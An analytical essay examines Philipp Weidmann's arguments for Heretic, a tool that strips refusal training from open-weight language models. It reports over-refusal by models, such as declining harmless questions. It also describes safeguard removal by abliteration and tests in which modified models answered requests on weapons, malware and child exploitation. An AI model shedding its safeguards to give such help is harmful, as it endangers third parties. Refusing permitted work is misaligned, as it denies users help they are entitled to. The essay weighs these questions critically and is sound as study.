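# Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's arguments against refusals in language models

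## Who Weidmann was and what he objected to

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who died in November 2026, was a software developer who published under the name p-e-w. His best-known work is Heretic, a free program from 2025 that alters downloadable language models so that they seldom refuse requests. Developers train their models to refuse some requests and describe this as part of making them safe. Weidmann called it censorship in the program's documentation, in posts on GitHub (a website where programmers publish and discuss code) and in remarks to journalists. His objections concern who may decide what a model says, who controls a model that runs on somebody's own computer, and whether training a model to be safe also makes it less capable.

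### Open weights and refusals

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine which word it produces next. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report of 31 May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials on a machine. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers send questions and receive answers. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released some of these models. Newspapers often call them open-source, which is a looser term, since a company may publish the weights but withhold the data and code that produced them.

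Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, from which it learns language, facts and some dangerous material. Refusal training comes later. Workers supply examples of requests the model should answer and requests it should decline, and further training adjusts the model's weights until it refuses without being told to. Refusal training is one part of what developers call "safety alignment", which means training a model to avoid harmful behaviour.

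NPR notes that some harmful requests get through if the user words them cleverly, for instance as a poem. Models also decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault known as over-refusal. A user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, recalled asking GPT-4 how much aspartame it would take to sweeten the ocean. The model refused to answer because sweetening the ocean would harm the ecosystem.

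A company that hosts its own model can add further checks around it, such as a filter that replaces an answer halfway through. Another Hacker News user reported that in the app for the Chinese model DeepSeek, a reply about Taiwan would begin and then be replaced by an apology, while the first downloadable release had no such block. (Someone else in the same discussion said that DeepSeek refuses all questions about Taiwan, but didn't say which version.) People who download a model don't get this kind of filter, which runs on the company's servers, but they do get any trained refusals, because those are stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned.

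Once somebody has downloaded a copy of the model, the developer has no practical control over it. The model runs without an internet connection, so the developer receives no record of what anyone asks. The developer cannot suspend users it does not know about, and it cannot correct their copies as it could correct a hosted service. It can remove the file from its own page or publish a better version, but people who have the old one can keep it and pass it on. Licence terms still apply, but the developer would need lawyers to enforce them.

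The same access lets anyone who has a copy of the model change its weights, and so change when it refuses. One way to do this without retraining the model is called abliteration. A modified model is an open-weight model that someone has altered after release, by any method, so that it seldom refuses. According to NPR, the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones.

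### Heretic from first release to archive

Weidmann automated abliteration, a technique that others had developed, so that people could use it without understanding a model's internals. The README of his program, *Heretic*, credits a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues and later articles by Jim Lai, and it lists six earlier programs by other people. Before Heretic, independent developers were publishing models that they had altered by hand, but this took specialist knowledge that most Heretic users did not need. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, therefore overstated the change when he told NPR that removing guardrails used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab.

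He created the repository on 21 September 2025. Nine days later it had one star (a bookmark GitHub users give to projects they like), according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The program drew wide notice in November, when Weidmann announced it on a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home and a long discussion followed on Hacker News.

The general press began covering the subject in May 2026, a few weeks after members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models. Financial Times reporters used Heretic to remove a Meta model's guardrails in under ten minutes. Their investigation appeared in The Irish Times on 25 May as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), and NPR's report followed six days later.

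By then Weidmann was preparing for the possibility that large platforms would drop his work. In a GitHub discussion he wrote that the Heretic Project was "under attack" and blamed "authoritarian attitudes towards AI". A representative of Meta served the project with a legal notice the same month, according to *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*. Like the program's name, the Latin quotation at the top of his GitHub post compares the project's treatment to the persecution of heretics. In it, the philosopher Giordano Bruno, whom the Roman Inquisition burned in 1600, tells his judges that they perhaps pass sentence with more fear than he feels in receiving it.

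In the rest of the post, Weidmann graded the project's dependence on outside companies and found that it relied on American companies for nearly everything. The code was on GitHub, the models were on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open-weight models), and the community was on Discord. The code had a German mirror, but it was read-only. He later announced a second platform for the community and a way to download releases from a distributed network of computers. In the post, he also listed himself as a weakness because he was the only maintainer who could change the code. He wanted to share the role eventually but worried about the effect on quality and security.

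In July 2026 he warned that he would have to stop. On 28 November he posted a farewell and archived the repository, which froze it. His death was discovered the next day. Contributors continue the project in a new repository, Vinay-Umrethe's *heretic*. Its description mentions removing censorship and also reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user.

### The three theses and where he stated them

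Anyone who wants Weidmann's position has to piece it together from short texts, most of which he wrote for people who already used the program. Three claims come up in them or in the discussion around them:

- Refusals are censorship, and a small number of companies impose it.
- People should control the models that they run.
- Safety training harms a model's ability.

The charge of censorship is the best documented. According to the opening of the README in March 2026, Heretic removes "censorship (aka "safety alignment")" from language models. The README contains very little argument for this description and never explains why a refusal counts as censorship. It makes the case almost entirely through word choice: the subtitle includes the phrase "censorship removal", a modified model is "decensored", and the developers' own term appears only in quotation marks, as an alias. (The README also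 puts "harmful" and "harmless" in quotation marks when it describes test requests, but that is weaker evidence, since they may simply be the labels of the two test sets.) In the GitHub discussion, Weidmann also accused Discord, a chat platform, of "strong censorship", so he evidently did not reserve the term for governments.

Weidmann came closest to giving a reason in his remarks to NPR, where he objected to a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable" and said that this produced "a stifling intellectual climate" in which he did not want to work. NPR took him to mean the big companies that make proprietary models. If so, his complaint covered models that his program, Heretic, cannot alter, because it works only on models whose weights are public. Google and OpenAI have released both proprietary and open-weight models.

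His belief in user control is just as clear, though he mostly expressed it as a slogan or a plan. The Heretic Project's website is headlined *Take control of the most important technology of our time* and says that modified models "always follow your instructions". The site's copyright line names Weidmann and other contributors, so the wording may not be his. In the GitHub discussion, which is his own, he said the aim was for people everywhere to have access to the code, the models and the community. His choice of licence is consistent with this. He released Heretic as free software, in the tradition that users should be able to run, study, change and share the programs they depend on.

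He gave NPR two supporting arguments. He said that a language model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that its use by criminals is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He also feared that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". The press has published no fuller account of his reasoning. His remarks to the Financial Times, as printed in The Irish Times, consist of usage figures and the boast that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

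Weidmann's own words give much less support to the claim about ability. In the README, he says that a modified model keeps as much of the original's "intelligence" as possible, and reports that Heretic does less damage than rival tools. Both statements compare the modified model with the original, so they concern only what is lost in removing refusals. He makes no claim there about whether the original had already lost ability when its developer trained it to refuse, a loss researchers call an alignment tax.

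Weidmann's comments on Hacker News are technical and don't connect safety training with lost ability either. In one, he wrote that alignment "has certainly become stronger" in newer models, meaning that it had become harder to remove. Other people in the thread did make that connection. One wanted "maximum factual knowledge and capabilities" from a model and thought corporations used the word safety for whatever protected their own interests. Another didn't want to have offensive conversations with a model but cared whether alignment made it less intelligent. The idea that safety training reduces ability clearly helped Heretic find an audience, but attributing it to Weidmann is less certain than attributing the other two arguments to him.

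### How widely people took up modified models

Several counts exist, and they measure different things.

| Date | Count | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | 9,476 GitHub stars for Heretic | A project list indexed by ecosyste.ms |
| March 2026 | "Well over 1,000" models that the community had made with Heretic | The README by p-e-w |
| May 2026 | More than 3,500 models made with Heretic, with 13 million downloads | Weidmann, in The Irish Times |
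| May 2026 | Over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, against about 600 in 2024 | NPR |
| November 2026 | About 44,000 GitHub stars for Heretic | GitHub's own counter |

The number of models has clearly grown. Weidmann's figures more than tripled between March and May, and although he had a reason to want large numbers, NPR independently reported a tenfold rise since 2024. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, also found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those stripped of guardrails by other methods.

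We can't conclude from the counts of 3,500 and 6,000 that Heretic produced more than half of all abliterated models, because the counts may follow different rules and some entries overlap. Uploaders often republish somebody else's model in a compressed format that runs on cheaper hardware, and a listing can show the original and the copy as separate models. One Hacker News user tested a third party's compressed copy of a model made with Heretic and found that it failed on a request that a larger version answered.

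Downloads are harder still to interpret. Thirteen million downloads across 3,500 models average roughly 3,700 each, though a few popular models probably account for much of the total. The figure doesn't show how many people use the models. One person may download the same model several times, or try ten and keep none, and an automated system may download a fresh copy every time it starts, while a single download can serve a whole office. The figure also doesn't show what people use the models for. The models run where nobody else can observe them, so NPR had to rely on anecdotes, which ranged from pornography and a request for help with scam calls to legitimate work in cybersecurity.

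## Whether a refusal is censorship, and who should decide

Weidmann called refusals censorship without defining the word, and the charge is much easier to defend under some definitions than others.

### A narrow and a broad meaning

In the narrow sense, censorship means a state suppressing speech, for instance by banning a newspaper or jailing a novelist. In the broad sense, any powerful body, including a company, is a censor if it withholds information from people. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) adopt a dictionary definition that refers only to "an authority" that limits which ideas people may express, so it could fit either sense.

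On the narrow meaning of censorship, Weidmann was wrong about most American models. Meta and Google are private companies that choose most of what their models decline. His argument was stronger for some Chinese models, because the state orders refusals that companies then train into them. Rules that China's internet regulator introduced in August 2023 require AI output to agree with "socialist core values". According to reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, the regulator also makes developers prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

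Weidmann needed the broad meaning of censorship because it covers the American refusals too, but it also covers a great deal that hardly anyone objects to. Ball and Hackemann, alignment researchers who want the research to continue, point out that every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output. They call a limit misuse only if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. Anyone who uses the broad meaning therefore still has to show that a particular refusal is wrong. Weidmann seems to have used the broad meaning while relying on the bad reputation of the narrow one.

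### Refusals, omissions and bias

A model can withhold information from a reader without refusing. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They use "hard censorship" for open refusals, error messages and stock denials, and "soft censorship" for the silent omission of something important, such as a description of Stalin that leaves out the accusations of genocide.

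The team asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals. There is no agreed list of what a model should mention about a politician, so to find omissions the team had another language model check each answer for mentions of crimes, and of good or harm done to human rights and to the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a point and one did not, the team counted the omission as soft censorship.

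Refusals often reflected the politics of the developer's home country. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information, so counting only refusals would have made it look open. Many other models showed no clear home-country pattern, so the abstract's claim that censorship is "predominantly tailored" to a domestic audience is a little too strong.

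The figures are also less reliable than they look. When Gemini replied that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, the checking model marked the answer as a refusal. The result on omissions for China rests on only nine of 57 Chinese-born figures, the ones for whom the models reached the 80% agreement about a crime. Most of the panel was Western, so a Russian or Chinese model could appear evasive merely by disagreeing with the majority. The researchers could not tell whether anybody had meant to suppress anything, and they say their use of the word censorship does not require intent. This matters because a model can omit things that nobody at its company chose to suppress. Western models avoid certain topics banned in China when the user writes in simplified Chinese, apparently because Chinese censors had already shaped the text the models learned from.

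Weidmann's program, Heretic, removes only the refusals that come from training. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and stock denials to filters outside the model, and only the remaining refusals to training. Removing the trained refusals does not supply facts that the developer filtered out of the training text, and there is no obvious reason why it should stop a model from leaving information out of its answers.

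On some subjects, models add caveats far more often than they refuse. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports 40,800 tests on six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models declined to discuss restricted books in 0.07% of the tests, or about 30 times. They usually answered with warnings or hedges, and added more of them for some types of book than others. The wording of the question also made a large difference.

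Political bias is a separate problem from refusal, because a biased model still answers. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his own company's model, and Ball and Hackemann note that its tone soon changed. A Hacker News user doubted that running Grok through Heretic would reduce its slant, and that doubt seems right.

Other refusals are ordinary product decisions. One person on Hacker News complained that models won't reproduce song lyrics anyone can find with a search engine, and another replied that a site needs a licence to print them. A company that declines to take that legal risk is acting much like a bookshop deciding what to stock. Whether its choice amounts to censorship in the broad sense depends on how easily its customers can go elsewhere.

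### Three requests

DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, both Chinese chatbots, decline to answer questions about the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. This is censorship in either sense, because the state requires the silence, the facts are a matter of public record, and a reader in China may have few other places to look. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to detect a subtler version in DeepSeek by comparing the reasoning the model writes before answering with the answer itself. A fact that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer can't have been left out through ignorance, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison with what other models mention.

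Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which one character beats another to death, and the model declines. The narrow meaning of censorship doesn't apply, because no state has intervened. Even the broad meaning fits badly, because the company isn't withholding information. The scene doesn't exist yet, and the novelist can write it or try another model. The closest comparison is a ghostwriter who turns down a commission. But if every popular model refused the same scenes, writers who relied on them would drift away from subjects that novels have always dealt with, even without a ban. Weidmann's complaint about the intellectual climate makes the most sense in that situation.

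The third request is for help in planning a mass attack. A company that trains its model to decline this request is withholding information, so this too is censorship in the broad sense. Ball and Hackemann give bomb-making instructions as an example of what developers now train models not to release, and observe that the same technique would work on historical facts or political opinions. Hackemann says in LMU's *The other side of AI safety* that the tools that make AI safe "can turn it into a censor".

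The broad definition therefore counts the refusals about Tiananmen and the bomb as censorship, though few people would judge them alike. They differ in who would be hurt by an answer and who gains from silence, and neither is part of the definition. Weidmann could have called both refusals censorship, but he would then have needed another argument to show that the refusal about the bomb was wrong.

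### The charge of paternalism

His complaint to NPR about a "very small set of entities" and a "stifling intellectual climate" contains the beginnings of such an argument. Filled out, it runs:

1. A few companies set the limits on what widely used models will say.
2. Adults can judge for themselves what to read and what to ask.
3. To restrict capable adults for their own good is to wrong them.
4. So the limits wrong the people who use the models.

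Weidmann stated only the first premise explicitly to NPR. The others, and the word "paternalistic", come from Ball and Hackemann, who set out a libertarian case against alignment research but do not accept it. The libertarian in their account argues that people can draft radical pamphlets in Microsoft Word and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every document. This resembles Weidmann's comparison with a search engine. The Word comparison is weaker than it looks, because a language model can write the pamphlet for the user and Word doesn't.

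Weidmann came closest to the later premises in a joke. When he took down his altered versions of Meta's Llama models after the company's legal notice, he announced that he was "recanting" and spoke of AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". This was surely sarcasm, although Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of his statement, presents it as a commitment that the project maintains. He called himself "Chief Heretic", and the same statement describes his plans to keep the software and the models available whatever any one company did. He was mocking people who believe they know what is good for everybody else, which is the belief that the charge of paternalism is about.

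The first premise is broadly true. Ball and Hackemann describe a market that is expensive to enter and dominated by a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China. They add that a company may apply the strictest government's rules to all its users, because separate versions for each region cost money. Still, Noels and colleagues found that Western models serving similar markets refused at quite different rates.

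Much of the Hacker News debate of November 2025 was about the second premise. One user feared that people were giving up their own moral standing for values that a model's creators had put into it, and that this would "totally wipe out intellectual diversity". Another looked at the requests in Heretic's test set, which include child abuse and suicide, and asked what intellectual diversity had to do with them. A third asked readers to imagine a model confined to the mainstream opinion of some earlier decade, and a user asking it whether it was normal to be attracted to the same sex. That is a good argument against letting the opinions of one period or company settle which questions get an answer, but it doesn't justify answering requests about how to abuse a child, which nobody expects later generations to accept.

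Someone in the discussion proposed a setting that would let users opt out of all restrictions. Others brought up suicides, including children's, that they blamed on chatbots. The second premise is about capable adults, but a model cannot reliably determine whether a user is one, and an adult who is usually capable may not be during a crisis.

### Speech, product design and harm to others

A common objection to calling a refusal censorship is that a model has no speech to censor. Ara's *AI must not be protected by the right to freedom of expression* (2026) takes this view because a chatbot has no intention to communicate. But freedom of expression also protects the people who receive information. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, argues that the law should start from them and, borrowing an example from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, that it is as bad for a reader when a government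 censors a political novel written by an algorithm as when it censors one by Tolstoy.

American courts have not resolved whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes a split between scholars who would protect it, at least through the rights of users, and those who would not. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks many chatbot outputs plainly qualify for protection, but reports that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to say so and that the case then settled.

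Even if the readers' side won completely, it would do little for Weidmann's complaint about companies. The right Bassini describes mainly protects people against governments, while a company's dealings with its users depend mainly on its terms of service. American courts have declined to treat social networks as the state. Ball and Hackemann think the First Amendment might even protect a company that manipulates its model's answers. So a user whom ChatGPT refuses has an interest in the answer but probably no legal claim to it.

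Companies are also entitled to design their own products, and a customer who dislikes one can choose another. But a few companies' decisions about refusals could affect much of what a country reads, whereas one newspaper's editorial line limits only its own readers. In a Reuters survey of six countries that Ball and Hackemann cite, the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and looking for information was the main use.

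Both research teams take this seriously, but neither concludes that models should stop refusing. Noels and colleagues want a wider range of models, including open-source ones, and more openness about how companies moderate them. Ball and Hackemann also want competition, along with independent audits and standard tests for suppressed information. They report an argument closer to Weidmann's position, that tricks for getting past a model's refusals are a kind of insurance, like virtual private networks for people behind a national firewall. By that reasoning, a modified model would be more dependable insurance. The comparison works best for Tiananmen, where the insurance is against a government.

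The strongest objection to the paternalism argument is that some refusals protect other people. Paternalism means restricting someone for that person's own good. A company that trains its model to refuse help with a mass attack is protecting the victims, so the attacker's capacity to judge for himself is irrelevant. A Hacker News user gave a clearer example of paternalism, saying that Gemini would not explain how to run an app with full administrator rights on a phone whose owner had already unlocked them. The owner bears most of that risk. The novelist's scene fits neither description because it puts nobody at much risk. The company may simply be protecting its reputation, which several people in the discussion took to be the real meaning of "AI safety". Such a refusal can still be objectionable because it puts the company's interests ahead of the user's.

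Weidmann could have replied that whoever sets the limits also decides what counts as harm to others. Ball and Hackemann share this worry, warning that a government could stretch the legal category of harmful content under the pretext of national security. This is a reason to want the rules published and open to challenge, and to distrust any single body that writes them, but it does not show that there should be no rule about bombs.

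### Whether unrestricted models would spread power

Weidmann argues that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". This argument doesn't depend on whether refusals count as censorship. It is right only if the powerful have such models, other people lack them, and the difference is large and lasting.

Governments and AI companies would almost certainly have models that don't refuse. A company that trains refusals into a model late in its development has the earlier version and can decide what its own staff may use. Governments have money and computing power and can recruit specialists. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that law enforcement might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. A ban on modified models would therefore restrict ordinary users much more than it would restrict governments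 or AI companies, which is the best point in Weidmann's argument.

In 2026, however, other people could get unrestricted models. Thousands of modified models were free, and a business named Abliteration was selling what it called "unrestricted AI" and released a cheaper version in October, according to Wright (2026) in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*. Weidmann was warning about a future in which platforms or governments had blocked access to these sources.

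Removing refusals probably does little to narrow the gap, because it makes a model more willing to help without making it more capable. The strongest models are closed, and open-weight ones trail them by some months. Large organisations can also run far more copies of a model than somebody with one computer at home. A modified model does give a person a little more power when a refusal is the only obstacle to something useful, such as an account of 1989 or a security test of their own website, but it doesn't give them more computing power or access to unreleased models. The public's position depends much more on whether companies keep publishing weights, so Weidmann's argument supports open weights better than it supports removing refusals. He gave no reason for "forever", and a lag of less than a year is not a permanent order as long as new weights keep appearing.

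Wide access also helps people who want to attack others. Wright reports that the cheaper product arrived in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Site owners were rushing to install the fix before criminals could exploit the flaws, and some took their sites offline. The timing doesn't show that anyone used the product in an attack, but it illustrates the risk.

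Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and patch their own flaws may keep an advantage over attackers with open-weight models. A small charity or local clinic is unlikely to have a team doing that work. Such organisations are not powerful in Weidmann's sense, and they could easily lose more to a well-equipped criminal than they would gain from a model that never refused them.

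## Whether users should control the models they run

Weidmann told NPR that a model is a tool much like a search engine, and his case for user control starts from that claim. If it is true, and if people are responsible for what they do with their tools, then anyone who runs a model on their own machine should be free to change it, including what it refuses to do. The Heretic website accordingly promises models that "always follow your instructions".

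### How far a model resembles a search engine

The comparison is partly fair. Models learn mostly from published text, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, accept that the internet already holds information relevant to biological and chemical weapons. But someone using a search engine has to choose among pages, spot the bad ones and fit the rest together. A model does that work for them and can answer further questions when they get stuck. Bengio and colleagues think novices can find and understand such information faster with a model than by searching. They cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

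A model can also encourage a user to do harm, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that this worried him more than the information models provide. He described modified models with a "bubbly persona" that praised a plan to build a bomb, and imagined the effect on somebody with no other social connection. Removing refusals probably doesn't make models cheerful, since developers already train them to be agreeable, but it lets them stay agreeable in response to requests they would otherwise have refused.

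Search engines remove links to images of child abuse and delist pages when courts order it, so Weidmann's comparison of language models to search engines doesn't support the idea that an information tool should have no limits. A better comparison for a downloaded model would have been an encyclopedia on the owner's shelf, which the publisher can't edit, though readers can't get interactive guidance from an encyclopedia.

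In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) compared models directly with web search to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what other available sources give. Tech Against Terrorism, the counterterrorism organisation he runs, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. His team also ran equivalent automated web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search. On the most dangerous weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

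This was a self-funded pilot covering 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and the result depends on how good the automated searches were. Still, it counts against the search-engine comparison. It also counts against blaming modified models in particular, because only two of the 27 models were modified, so at least 13 of the 15 that beat the public web on weapons still had their refusal training.

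### What ownership permits

With most tools, responsibility falls on the user. If a man stabs somebody with a kitchen knife, prosecutors charge him, not the manufacturer. But that arrangement works only if the police can find the user, and a model running offline leaves no record with its developer. It also works badly for an attack that kills many people, since punishing the attacker afterwards doesn't help the victims. And several people may have contributed: the developer who released the weights, the person who removed the refusals, whoever uploaded the result and whoever used it. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

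Owning a computer gives a person a strong claim to decide what runs on it. The claim is strongest when nobody else is affected, such as when someone writes fiction for their own amusement or asks about an illness they would rather not describe to a company. Bengio and colleagues list keeping sensitive data away from third parties as one of the benefits of open weights.

What people do in private can still hurt others. Someone can use a model on their own laptop to write messages that cheat a pensioner in another country. Most people who alter a model will never do anything like that, so the possibility doesn't show that altering one is wrong. But owning the machine isn't enough to settle the question, because how much freedom owners should have depends partly on how much harm altered models make likely, which has to be judged from evidence.

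Altering one's own copy of a model affects what one person can do with it, but publishing the altered copy gives it to strangers whose intentions the uploader can't know, and the uploader can't get it back. Weidmann's project supplied the program for altering models and also published finished ones. His own figure of 13 million downloads refers to finished models, which suggests that a great many users took a copy somebody else had altered. An argument from ownership doesn't justify uploading, so he also needed an argument for the freedom to publish, and he gave very little of one.

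The ownership argument also does not cover a modified model that a company runs for paying customers. Hadley points out that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large to run on home hardware, but that a business in a permissive country could remove its refusals and sell access. Much like ChatGPT's customers, the business's customers would depend on an operator who could watch them or cut them off.

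### The Financial Times and Alice test

In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice ran the best-known test of what modified models will answer, using altered versions of models from Meta, Google and others. According to The Irish Times, the modified models answered requests about biological weapons, malicious software and child exploitation, and the altered Meta model answered on topics that the original had refused to discuss.

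Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said it tests open models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk enough. Alice had not warned Meta, Google or GitHub before it shared its findings.

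GitHub, one of the American companies whose power over his project worried Weidmann, gave the answer closest to his view. It bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows source code that somebody could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits the security community overall. This is a version of the tool argument. Unlike Weidmann's version, which rests on what the user is entitled to do, it rests on a judgement that the benefits exceed the harm, and that judgement could change if the harm grew.

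The test established that the refusals had gone, but not that the answers gave users more ability to do harm, which is known as uplift. The published account doesn't compare the answers with what a search would have produced, and a fluent answer can be wrong. Alice also sells protection against this sort of problem, so it had a reason to make the findings sound alarming. Uplift is the wrong measure for child exploitation, though, because a story that sexualises a child is objectionable in itself, even if nobody learns anything from it.

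### Evidence on uplift

Most of the careful research on uplift concerns biology, and much of it uses harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, since a realistic experiment could break laws or treaties. The largest laboratory trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Neither group was taught how to do the tasks.

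Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 (success is less likely with a model) to 2.62. People with models got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

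The results look very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems that required no laboratory. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, and only ten of them did the written and multiple-choice problems. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice at questioning a model might gain more.

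These findings are compatible, because a model can supply knowledge but somebody still has to handle the equipment and notice when a procedure is going wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts uplift as real only when a novice becomes competent in practical skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the one task where they could check, though few of their participants had much experience.

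Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Earlier studies found little or no effect, while a more recent one by Anthropic found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. All of this research is dated, because the trials used models from 2025 and the September review reports that current ones can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, the best modified models were probably about as capable by the summer of 2026 as the models in these trials.

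None of the three trials compared a modified model with its original, which is the comparison that matters most for judging Heretic, so the evidence is only indirect. Nearly 90% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If refusals hardly hindered them, removing those refusals would have helped them little. This is some defence of Weidmann's program, but only because the existing safeguards seem to have been weak.

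Hadley's pilot suggests who would notice the difference. Across all the models, compliance rose from 17% when the user announced a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Refusals therefore seem to work best against people who are too careless or too agitated to invent an excuse, and those are the people for whom a modified model changes most. (The model that complied with 89% also shows that "always follow your instructions" was a slight exaggeration.)

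### Uses that critics accept, and reports of misuse

Some of Weidmann's critics see good reasons to want models with their refusals removed. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that they can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Network defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers, so a model that refuses attackers will often refuse defenders too. Hadley regards removable guardrails as a serious threat but says he isn't arguing against publishing weights. He lists cost, privacy and control among the reasons organisations choose open models, and says these models let countries without a leading AI company run capable systems under their own laws.

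Many of the benefits people cite come from open weights and have little to do with refusals. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes, but a clinic can adapt a model to its notes without removing the refusals. The access that lets the clinic do this also lets anyone remove them, and developers have not found a dependable way to prevent removal while still allowing adaptation.

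The anecdotes of misuse that NPR collected are thin. A user on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to somebody who wanted help with scam calls. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, described a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI, though the claim may have been a boast.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave practical help in a real plot or attack. The count covers at least 11 AI tools, so it doesn't measure how much modified models contributed. NPR notes that people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots whose guardrails were in place. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in a paper that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have generally preferred cheap and simple technology. Hadley agrees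 with most of this but draws the opposite lesson, because a modified model on a private computer is cheap and simple, and no company can see it. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to take up modified models, but it isn't evidence that many have done so.

### Meta's notice and the Llama licence

In May 2026, a law firm acting for Meta sent a legal notice by email objecting to Weidmann's work. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, Weidmann removed the altered Llama models from every repository the project controlled, which left any copies that other people held. Techyon reports that in his mock recantation he also said Meta had created Llama in legally and ethically questionable circumstances, and mentioned the lawsuits and investigations the company faced. This was a fair criticism of Meta's standing to object, but it doesn't answer the objection.

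*Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that Meta's specific claims were not fully public and suggests that they may have concerned Llama's licence. This is plausible because Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids anyone who uses that model to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to help others do so. It is not known whether the notice relied on this clause or which versions of Llama it covered.

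Under a licence of this kind, a person can have a model without being allowed to do everything they could do with it. The clause makes no exception for harmless purposes, so it would apply to somebody who only wanted the model to stop refusing to print song lyrics. The policy also denies individuals and companies based in the European Union some rights to models that handle images as well as text, except as users of somebody else's product. Weidmann's complaint has some force here, because people who download Llama 4 must accept Meta's conditions even when they run it on their own hardware, and some of those conditions have no obvious connection with safety.

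In practice, Meta can enforce its terms mainly against people who publish, because it can find a public repository and write to the owner. A developer who wants to prevent private alteration has to act before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training text or by not releasing the model.

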